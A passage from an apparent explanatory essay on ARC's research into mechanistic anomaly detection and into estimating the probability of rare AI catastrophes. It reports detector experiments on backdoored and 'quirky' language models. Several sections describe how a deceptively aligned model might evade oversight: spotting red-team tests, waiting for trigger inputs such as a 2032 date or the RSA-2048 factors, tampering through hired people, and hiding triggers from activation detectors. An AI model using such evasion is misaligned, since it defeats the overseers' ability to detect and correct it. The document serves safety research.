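Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault, and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. He suspects that much smaller changes, such as a thief using a different type of drill, would set off constant alarms. Others at ARC agreed that there would be false alarms but expected them only in stranger situations. Without a working algorithm, they could not settle the disagreement. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

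The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. In training, developers can discard a flagged example or have someone review it. If an AI proposes many plans, they can choose one that the detector doesn't flag. ARC argues that this could still give superhuman results, because a plan can be too clever for people to understand and yet protect the diamond in a familiar way. After deployment, operators can shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. But ARC acknowledges that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe if the stakes are high enough, and that people may not be able to judge the flagged case.

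In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and an AI may have to do something unprecedented to deflect it. A hostile AI might also do something unprecedented while everyone is distracted. A detector that blocks both actions would stop the hostile AI from rebelling but would also let the meteor hit.

### Distinguishing a new defence from a new deception

Xu wants the cameras to show the diamond for the normal reason, which is that it is in the vault, but accepts any reason for it being there. An AI could then defend the diamond in new ways.

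One way to do this uses two sensors, such as a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is in place in half of the trusted cases, and each sensor reports a diamond in about half of them. Both sensors report one in about half of the cases, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent, because they respond to the same diamond. Any explanation of the trusted cases must include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare occasions when separate faults make both sensors report a diamond.

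On a new input, the detector searches for a part of the explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading but not for their agreement. If somebody has tampered with both sensors, such a part exists, because it can include each fault but leave out the combination of the two, which was hardly ever needed to explain the trusted cases. But if a new defence has kept the diamond in place, any part that accounts for each reading must include the fact that the defence worked. The ordinary link from the diamond to the sensors then accounts for their agreement too, so no such part exists.

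ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside in 2022 until it knew more about how explanations would work. The method also assumes that faults rarely occur together in the trusted cases. If they often did, the explanation would have to include the combination, and tampering would go undetected.

Another proposal is to look for inconsistencies that incomplete tampering can cause. Suppose we remove half of an AI's actions. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. If it was faking the pictures, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. A detector could remove different sets of actions and use the predictor to check whether the cameras ever disagree.

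Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has several doubts. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, though he thinks an efficient search could probably handle that. He is more worried about an AI that gets someone else to do the tampering. If it hires people, removing the order to hire them removes all the tampering at once and leaves no contradiction. Honest plans can also fail the test. If a thief attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half the defence leaves some cameras showing false pictures and others true ones.

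ARC has also studied an easier problem, called safe distillation, in which a trusted model determines the right answer. Suppose developers trust a slow model s and have trained a fast model f to do the same task, but don't trust f. Christiano and colleagues propose finding an explanation π of why the two models agree on D, so that

G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | π)

is low. On a new input x*, G then estimates s(x*) from π and a record of f's computation, without running s. If the estimate differs from f(x*), f may no longer be behaving as s would.

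The explanation may still be very hard to find, even though nobody has to decide here what counts as a usual reason. Matolcsi compares a fast chess network with a slow program that works through every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to steps in the program's search.

### Quirky language models

Experiments so far have tested simpler detectors, which measure how much a model's internal activity differs from its activity in trusted cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in two ways. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names associated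 with "Bob". The faulty rule often gave the right answer anyway.

The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names absent from the trusted set. One common detector computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case's activations are from the trusted average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

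Johnston and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
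| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but none was reliable on every task and model. On city populations, they worked well for Mistral but no better than chance for Llama, though both models had learned the faulty rule. Unlike the sentiment task, this task also had an extreme difference between the easy and hard questions, because the correct answers changed from nearly all "yes" to nearly all "no". The best scores also somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, since developers without examples of the anomaly couldn't know in advance which detector would do best.

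The best detector that used only trusted cases had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 20% of anomalies at a threshold that flags 1% of normal cases. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test cases did better, with best averages of 0.936 and 0.791.

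Some of the earlier success may have come from a shortcut. The original version of the task used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could do well by detecting that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector improved on only one task and became much worse on many. They also trained a probe on common misconceptions, inspired by the probe that had scored above 0.99 on Anthropic's planted triggers. It averaged only 0.642 for Mistral.

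Combining detectors didn't help much either. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a 0.99 correlation with the scores of a detector that counted sparse autoencoder features never seen in the trusted cases. Both methods apparently relied on the same differences in the activations.

These results are only indirect evidence that a detector needs a specific explanation of the model's success. The detectors rely on a description of typical activity, which doesn't explain why the model answers correctly. Their failures show that such a description isn't always enough, but not that a fuller explanation would have done better.

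### Functional attribution

A more recent method avoids looking at activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted cases and on a new case. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. The basic score for a new input x is the average, over all trusted cases z, of

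Corr(loss on z, loss on x),

where the correlation is taken across the changed versions of the model. The loss on x measures how far each version departs from the original model's own output, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. A low score means that the trusted cases don't account for the output.

Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a hidden mechanism must not disturb ordinary performance, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that have little effect on the network's output for ordinary inputs. They tested this in a small image network with about 12,500 weights.

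Tests on larger image models with planted triggers used a rating that combines how far a defence reduces successful attacks with how much it lowers accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one can score up to 1. When 5% of the training data contained the trigger, the new method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. When only 0.1% did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may be due to weaker attacks, which leave less for a defence to prevent, but it also suggests that success with common triggers may not carry over to rare ones.

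The results for language models were stronger. In one test, a 2-billion-weight model responded with hostility whenever a user's biography showed they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.554, and functional attribution scored 0.982. On another model, trained to hide its trigger from detectors that read activations, the scores were 0.660 and 1.000, respectively.

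This is good evidence that a detector can sometimes work without a formal explanation of the model. But each test used only 313 normal cases. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million cases. The attackers had also prepared only for detectors that read activations, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against someone trying to evade it.

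Planted triggers may also be easier to separate from normal behaviour than deceptive alignment would be, because they add a mechanism that the model doesn't need on trusted cases. A deceptively aligned model might use the same planning and knowledge of the world on every input, so its losses on harmful and trusted cases could rise and fall together.

The method needs cases in which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and there may be none for a deceptively aligned model. It also takes much more compute than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less compute-intensive detector first and applying the method only to the cases it flags.

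### No precise conjecture yet

ARC has no comparable experiment for its own version, because it hasn't yet defined that version precisely. Christiano and colleagues' formulas depend on an estimator G that doesn't exist in general form, and the worst-case proposal depends on a rule for dividing an explanation into parts. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provide serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how the method would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

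Winer thinks a working method for detecting when a good result has an unusual cause would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and many of his colleagues are still optimistic that one is possible. ARC now treats this method as an optional part of its plan and has mostly put it aside while trying to explain why models achieve a low loss.

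## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe nobody has observed

ARC's other proposed use for explanations, unlike anomaly detection, is a well-defined mathematical problem. Low probability estimation is the task of computing

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small to measure by sampling. As before, M is the model and C is the catastrophe detector. If developers can afford a billion runs, they need such a method for probabilities below about one in a billion. ARC hopes they could then train the model to lower the estimate until it is acceptably small, without ever seeing a catastrophe.

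### What the catastrophe detector has to do

ARC's main example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must not happen even once, such as suggesting an action that creates a doomsday device. A detector for such actions needs a reasonable chance of catching any of them, and developers must be able to build a useful assistant that almost never sets it off. ARC assumes running the detector on every output after training would cost too much, since otherwise developers could use it to filter the outputs. Filtering can also be dangerous in an emergency if there is no safe action to fall back on.

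Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. ARC's default proposal is to use a weaker AI that people trust and give it several advantages. It could take more time to think than the assistant, question the assistant about each part of a suggestion, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

A much smarter assistant might still find catastrophic actions that the weaker AI doesn't recognise. If the weaker AI recognises one in a thousand of them, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, but it may still be higher for a deceptive model than for a benign one. If the weaker AI recognises none and the assistant can predict this, the assistant can act catastrophically while the estimate stays at zero. The weaker AI could also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes, much as image classifiers mislabel slightly altered pictures. If a benign model triggers these false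 alarms more often than a deceptive model takes catastrophic actions that the weaker AI recognises, the estimate can't be used to distinguish the two models.

A detector that rarely works could still help to protect the diamond in the vault, because even a very skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate the probability of a detected theft, they could train the vault's AI to lower it, and so prevent thefts, without any examples of sophisticated tampering. ARC hopes to make detectors more robust with mechanistic anomaly detection, but it considers estimation the harder problem and has given it priority.

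### Why a search for bad inputs can fail

Developers usually look for rare failures with a red team, a group that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then train the model to behave well on those inputs. A deceptively aligned model can defeat this method by recognising the red team's inputs. For example, Hilton's model misbehaves once the year is 2032, so to test it, a red team would need inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough, because an intelligent model could detect other details that don't fit.

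Sometimes nobody can find a bad input even when they know exactly what triggers the behaviour. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit string. It is quick to compute, but nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that the probability of any particular string is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaves only when its input scrambles to one chosen string, the estimated probability of misbehaviour is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

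To use an estimator, testers therefore need only a distribution that contains a convincing article from 2032 somewhere, whereas a search requires them to produce the article itself. Hilton suggests randomising the details they can't predict, such as the president's name. If an article must get twelve details right and each random choice has a one-in-ten chance of being right, about one article in a trillion will be convincing. An algorithm might detect three neurons that each check a detail, and work out from the weights that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, without identifying what would make any of them fire.

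The deceptive model's errors may also reveal it. ARC expects the model to occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on its harmful aims, however good it is at recognising tests. If this happens once in a trillion tests, a red team will almost certainly miss it. But it still raises the model's probability of catastrophe above a benign model's, and a good enough estimator could detect the difference.

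### Following the activations through the network

One way to get such an estimate is layer-by-layer activation modelling. ARC treats the detector as a second neural network attached to the end of the model, so that the two together turn an input x into a 0 or a 1. If the combined network has n steps, f₀ to fₙ₋₁, then

x₀ = x, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and xₙ = C(M(x)).

The method calculates how the activations are distributed at each layer:

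1. Describe the input distribution D by a probability distribution P₀.
2. Use each Pᵢ and the weights of the next step to calculate Pᵢ₊₁, an approximate distribution of the next layer's activations.
3. Read off the probability that the last distribution, Pₙ, gives to the output 1.

If P₀ is a finite list of inputs, the calculation is exact, but it amounts to running the model on every input in the list. When nobody can find a catastrophic input, the list won't contain one and the estimate will be zero. A broader P₀ can give some probability to inputs that nobody has written down.

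The simplest broad choice is a Gaussian, a bell curve extended to many dimensions. To specify it, the method needs only the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. Operations such as ReLU usually make Gaussian activations non-Gaussian, so the method calculates the averages and covariances after each layer and continues with the Gaussian that has those values. Christiano and colleagues had described the same procedure in 2022 under the name covariance propagation.

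Approximating an activation with a Gaussian of the same average and standard deviation can badly distort the probability of rare events. Suppose an activation follows a Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, its average is about 0.40 and its standard deviation about 0.58. A Gaussian with these values puts a quarter of its probability below zero, although the activation can't be negative. The true chance of a value above 4 is about 3 in 100,000, but this Gaussian gives about 3.5 in ten billion, some 90,000 times too low. Hilton's team had a similar problem with language models, where a Gaussian fitted typical outputs but not rare ones.

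ARC would also use the Gaussian version in training. Developers would look for the input Gaussian with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then adjust the model to lower that probability. ARC's variant of the sparse autoencoder also works layer by layer, though its score may not account for a feature like lethality.

ARC considers the framework fundamentally flawed. One of its two reasons is that each layer's description discards how the activations were computed, so in ARC's earlier example the method can't tell that two layers computing the same h(x) always agree. More generally, the method assumes that the approximation errors in different layers are unrelated, which is false if the layers process information in related ways. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

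The second flaw would remain even then. The activations a model produces are always consistent with some input, and the model might check this, for example by computing a quantity in two ways and comparing the results. An estimator whose distribution includes inconsistent activations will predict that the check sometimes fails, though it never does. If the model's behaviour depends on the check, the estimate could be arbitrarily wrong.

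Allowing only consistent activations creates a different problem, because the estimate is then the exact answer for some distribution of inputs. ARC gives the example of a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, where no efficient method can determine which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), halfway between 0 and 1/N. But an exact answer can be above zero only if some input really gives 1 and the distribution includes it. The estimator can't find this out, so it generally has to return 0. It would also return 0 for a catastrophic input that may exist but that nobody can find. ARC tentatively concludes that an estimator should store quantities such as averages and covariances, even if no real distribution has exactly those values.

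### Three conditions and a hidden signal

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the probabilities of more common events, whatever form the description takes. It imagines a detector that responds only when an action is too large in 20 different directions at once. If a separate feature makes the action too large in each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimated probability that the detector responds is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate is reasonable only if the features are independent.

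The earlier estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ came from three independent conditions, here called A, B and C, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Suppose the model has an internal signal that switches on all three conditions and is active on one input in 100 million, but the explanation leaves the signal out.

| Quantity | Estimate without the signal | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each condition | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
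| Probability that A and B both hold | 10⁻¹² | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Probability that all three hold | 10⁻¹⁸ | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Probability of B on inputs where A holds | 1 in a million | About 1 in 100 |

The true probability of catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁸, so the estimate is too low by a factor of at least ten billion. Measuring the three conditions separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the signal causes only 1% of the cases in which each condition holds. The last row of the table could reveal it, but condition A holds only once in a million runs. Collecting 100 such cases would take about 100 million runs, and in that many runs the testers could expect to see a catastrophe anyway.

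An estimator that works from the weights could avoid these runs if the explanation included the signal, even with the rest of the explanation unchanged. It would add the signal's probability, 10⁻⁸, to the 10⁻¹⁸ from independent coincidences.

Some common causes can be detected without tracing each one. ARC's earlier example of 200 conditions gave an estimate of (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If there are 20 properties, each present in half of all inputs, and each condition fails only when the three properties it concerns are all absent, then an input with most of the properties will probably meet every condition. ARC describes a method that treats the conditions as independent only among inputs with the same number of properties, and then averages over that number. With these figures, the method raises the estimate to about 0.7%, nearly three billion times higher. The estimate improves entirely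 because the method accounts for every condition being more likely to hold when more properties are present. That pattern runs through the whole list, whereas the hidden signal is a single mechanism that a summary of the other parts could easily miss.

Training against a faulty estimate can make it more misleading. If training made each of the three conditions hold on only one input in ten million but left the signal unchanged, the estimate would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻²¹, while the true probability stayed near 10⁻⁸. The Alignment Research Center lists a related difficulty, cherry-picking, in which the way an algorithm finds an explanation might systematically bias the estimate.

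The common cause could also lie in the inputs. The three conditions might correspond to subjects that people tend to raise together. An ordinary-sized sample would contain too few of these cases to show the connection, and ARC's standard covers it only if the model has learned it, which it may not have.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

Exact answers are infeasible in general, because accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary efficient function is at least NP-hard. ARC argues that developers can recognise a deceptive model without exact answers. Catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen often by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses one should have a far higher probability of catastrophe than a benign model.

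As a hypothetical example, the probability of a catastrophe might be 10⁻³⁰ for the benign model and 10⁻¹² for the deceptive one, which misclassifies a test as real use once in a trillion inputs. An estimator that could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish the two, because it would return at most 10⁻²⁴ for the benign model and at least 10⁻¹⁸ for the deceptive one.

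This works if the errors are similar for both models, but the hidden signal causes an error for only one of them. Suppose a benign and a deceptive model share the three conditions, but only the deceptive model has the signal. An explanation that omits the signal gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ for both, though the true probabilities differ by a factor of ten billion. ARC can therefore tolerate error only if the explanation includes whatever makes the model act catastrophically on purpose, so the explanation still needs to be competitive.

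Even when the explanation is complete, a small probability can also be lost in the estimator's error. An estimator may add up many contributions, including false alarms from the detector, and the total may have an uncertainty of 10⁻⁹. A deceptive model's contribution of 10⁻¹² is a thousandth of that uncertainty. Training to lower the total would mostly reduce the larger contributions and might leave the deceptive model's contribution unchanged.

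A deceptive model could make its contribution even smaller by waiting for something that testers can't produce. In Christiano's example, the model waits for the factors of RSA-2048, which have about 309 digits each. If testers fill their inputs with random digits, a number of this length has a chance below 10⁻³⁰⁰ of being one of the factors. No realistic estimator would detect such a small contribution, even if the explanation clearly showed the trigger.

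As a partial remedy, Hilton suggests defining the distribution by a property of its inputs. Testers could ask about inputs that contain two factors of RSA-2048, even if they couldn't write such an input themselves. The trigger would then be common in D, and an estimator that could work with such a definition would return a high probability. But the testers would first have to think of this kind of trigger. ARC acknowledges that a model may know it will encounter a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't construct. ARC hopes to build the model's knowledge of future inputs into the estimate, which is again a problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

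### Tests on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranked one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token. They tested eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. In each distribution, every token was independent of the others.

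The experiments used 256 target tokens for each distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true probabilities came from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each method was allowed only as much computation as about 65,000 runs. Naive sampling with this budget almost never finds the target.

One of the two groups of methods compared was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target is more common, and corrects for the change. Each sampled input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) of a success, where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. For example, if an input that produces the target has probability 10⁻⁸ originally and 1/100 in the new distribution, it counts as one millionth of a success each time it is drawn.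 One importance sampling method raised the probability of each token separately, according to how much it seemed to favour the target. The other moved through the possible inputs by changing one token at a time, which let it find tokens that favour the target in combination.

The second group of methods uses activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare event. The better of these methods, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n inputs into n² artificial cases, so 65,000 inputs would give more than four billion. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent. A simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and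 the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which clearly beat naive sampling. The Gaussian method was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The importance sampling method that changes tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that searches for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

The method closest to ARC's approach lost to a search for bad inputs. This version was limited because it used only the activations just before the output, whereas ARC hopes to use the structure of earlier layers. The test also favoured search, because every target had already appeared in random samples, and none was like a SHA-256 output for which nobody can find an input. But single tokens and independent inputs are much simpler than a plan carried out over many steps, so the result gives little reason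 to expect the method to work on real catastrophes.

Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know for a real catastrophe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated their comparison and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a suitable input. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

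Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Applied to the three conditions, it would first estimate the probability of A, then of B among the cases where A holds, then of C among those where both hold. The product is

10⁻⁶ × 1/100 × about 1 = about 10⁻⁸,

which is correct even though nobody has identified the signal. Parulekar and Liu's levels measure how close the target token is to having the highest score. Their algorithm discards the cases furthest from the target, copies the rest, varies the copies and repeats.

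This works only if the cases are realistic, and the algorithm draws them from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. In some tests on hexadecimal characters, its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution was inaccurate at extreme values. A signal that never appeared in the ordinary activations could cause the same kind of error.

Which method came out ahead depended on how the score penalised mistakes. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate p of a true probability q is

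q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The scoring rule penalises an estimate ten times too low by about 6.7 and one ten times too high by about 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, so it beat the new method under this rule. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. Developers screening for catastrophes might reasonably prefer overestimates, provided the false alarms don't overwhelm them. Parulekar and Liu also mention recent work on networks with random weights, where estimates made without sampling can beat sampling even for rare events.

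### Rare answers to a known question

Wu and Hilton chose inputs at random and always took the model's most likely next token. In ordinary use, a chatbot picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given question, using another model to judge whether each answer is harmful.

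Five models trained to refuse harmful requests first received 313 of them. For each request, the table compares the answer built from the most likely token at each step with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
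| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They can mix this version with the original, or use it for the first few tokens and let the original finish. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, as in Wu and Hilton's importance sampling. The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

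Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of answering harmfully. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings was 28%, about two million times higher. The comparison used 10,000 samples, too few to confirm a probability as low as 10⁻⁷, but the rewordings with the highest estimates did soon produce harmful answers under ordinary sampling.

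Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst risk among questions they hadn't yet examined. If F(t) is the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. Both groups were random samples of rewordings of the same requests, so this doesn't test whether the prediction would hold under a distribution shift.

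The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. The researchers warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge can't recognise. They tested the method only on single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

It also can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the request. For Anthropic's model that inserts security flaws when the year is 2024, the method could correctly report almost no risk for a request dated 2023. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's, which average over many inputs, but developers would still need a distribution of inputs that includes requests dated 2024.

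## A test for whether an explanation matches the model

In the hidden signal example, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is far too low, but nothing about the estimate shows this. Until 2025, ARC also had no fixed standard for judging whether an estimation method was good enough. It then chose random sampling as the standard. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator given a suitable explanation should be able to deduce a model's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as sampling could with the same compute.

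### The conditions

Let θ be the model's weights and M_θ(x) the score the model gets on input x, so that M_θ includes the catastrophe detector or other scoring rule the developers use. The inputs are random strings of n bits, but M_θ can begin with a generator that turns these into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. A tolerance ε sets the computation budget, which grows as ε shrinks.

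In the first version that the Alignment Research Center considers, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, such that for every ε:

1. The explanation is at most a fixed multiple of the model's size: |π| ≤ O(|θ|).
2. The estimator takes about as long as running the model 1/ε² times: its running time is O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
3. The squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
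4. The estimator is mechanistic.

The notation O(...) means "up to a constant factor". Conditions 2 and 3 together describe what sampling achieves. If developers run a model N = 1/ε² times and average the scores, the expected squared error is the variance divided by N. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the model is right half the time, the variance is 0.25 and sampling with 10,000 runs is typically off by half a percentage point. An estimator with the same budget has to do at least as well.

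The explanation has to be short because ARC wants to build it during training, and updating it should not take much longer than updating the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have far more structure than its own size could hold.

Without the fourth condition, sampling alone would meet the standard, and no explanation would be needed. ARC doesn't formally define "mechanistic", but it gives examples. Suppose π suggests that a model's average output is 0, and G runs the model on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the outputs for only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and give it no reason to treat the others as similar. If the model always outputs 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and G may return 1 only if π contains that explanation.

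Mike Winer of ARC applies the same rule to every part of a model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. He illustrates the rule by asking how many whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Each number that does scores +1, and every other number scores −1. If the scores of a million checked numbers add up to 2,000, sampling divides that total by a million and estimates an average of 0.002. A mechanistic estimator that treats the numbers as unrelated divides it by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.000002. It may still choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to the unchecked ones.

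### Contexts, training and trust

This first version has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the value of E[M_θ(x)], and the estimator could copy it out. To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation may depend on the weights but not on the context, and G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random. Condition 3 becomes

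E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ possible questions, so a table of answers would not fit into π. ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts, not in every one, because the context could be a computer program that M_θ runs. An estimator that was accurate in every context would have to predict what any program does without an explanation of that program.

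An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the random choices of data, and produces the weights θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm starts from the same seed, so it can follow every step of training, and must produce π in time O(Time(T)). The conjecture is that every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that meets the standard on average over seeds and contexts. The previous version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can produce the worst possible weights and the explaining algorithm can produce the most helpful explanation.

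ARC allows G to use π without checking that it is true. Suppose T tries many sets of weights until it finds one whose average output is, by chance, far from what its structure would suggest. An algorithm that tracked the search can output this fact but not a short proof of it, so G has to use it unverified. An estimator that checked everything might need |θ| times as long. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical for a large model, so confidence in an explanation has to come from the process that produced it.

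In the most general version, the architecture is a universal computer, so θ can be any program, stopped after a million steps. An estimator that met the standard there would meet it for every architecture. ARC also considers random programs with no explanation, where G would have to search for the structure itself. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" because the estimate must approach the right answer for every program as the budget grows.

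### What it means to lose to sampling

To explain why deduction might keep up with sampling, ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation that assumes independence puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference is too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must cause it.

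Several parts of the circuit may use the same inputs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for one input in eight. Treating the two brackets as independent gives one in sixteen, which is wrong because x₂ appears in both. An explanation can include this overlap, and G can then correct the estimate without running the circuit. Or only the first ten bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the explanation includes only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G uses its budget to check the combinations.

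ARC concludes that if G still does worse than sampling when given π, then π omits some of the structure, so comparing G with sampling tests the explanation. For example, the eight-input circuit used to illustrate surprise accounting always outputs TRUE, so the variance is zero and condition 3 allows no error. Sampling gets the right answer from a single run. The 23-bit explanation passes the test, but the one that still predicted FALSE on 56 inputs fails at any budget too small to check every input.

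The diagnosis assumes that the principle is true and that G makes full use of π. If either assumption is wrong, an estimator could do worse than sampling even with a complete explanation. The diagnosis also makes the principle hard to refute, because defenders can blame any failure on not having found the complete explanation yet. Networks with random weights are a cleaner test because they have learned nothing, so π can be empty and any failure must come from the estimator.

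### When "zero" is a good enough answer

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe with probability p. Its score is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the variance is p(1 − p). An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², and with a budget of N runs it passes if

p² ≤ p(1 − p)/N, or N ≤ (1 − p)/p.

For a probability of one in a billion, the condition works out as follows.

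| Budget, in runs of the model | Catastrophes expected in a sample of that size | Permitted error | Does "zero" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | About 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes, its error is 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁹ | 1 | About 10⁻⁹ | Borderline |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | About 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | No |

With a million runs, any estimate between zero and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ passes. An explanation that leaves out the trigger therefore passes, and so does an empty one. An estimate of zero starts to fail only when there are enough runs that sampling would probably find a catastrophe anyway.

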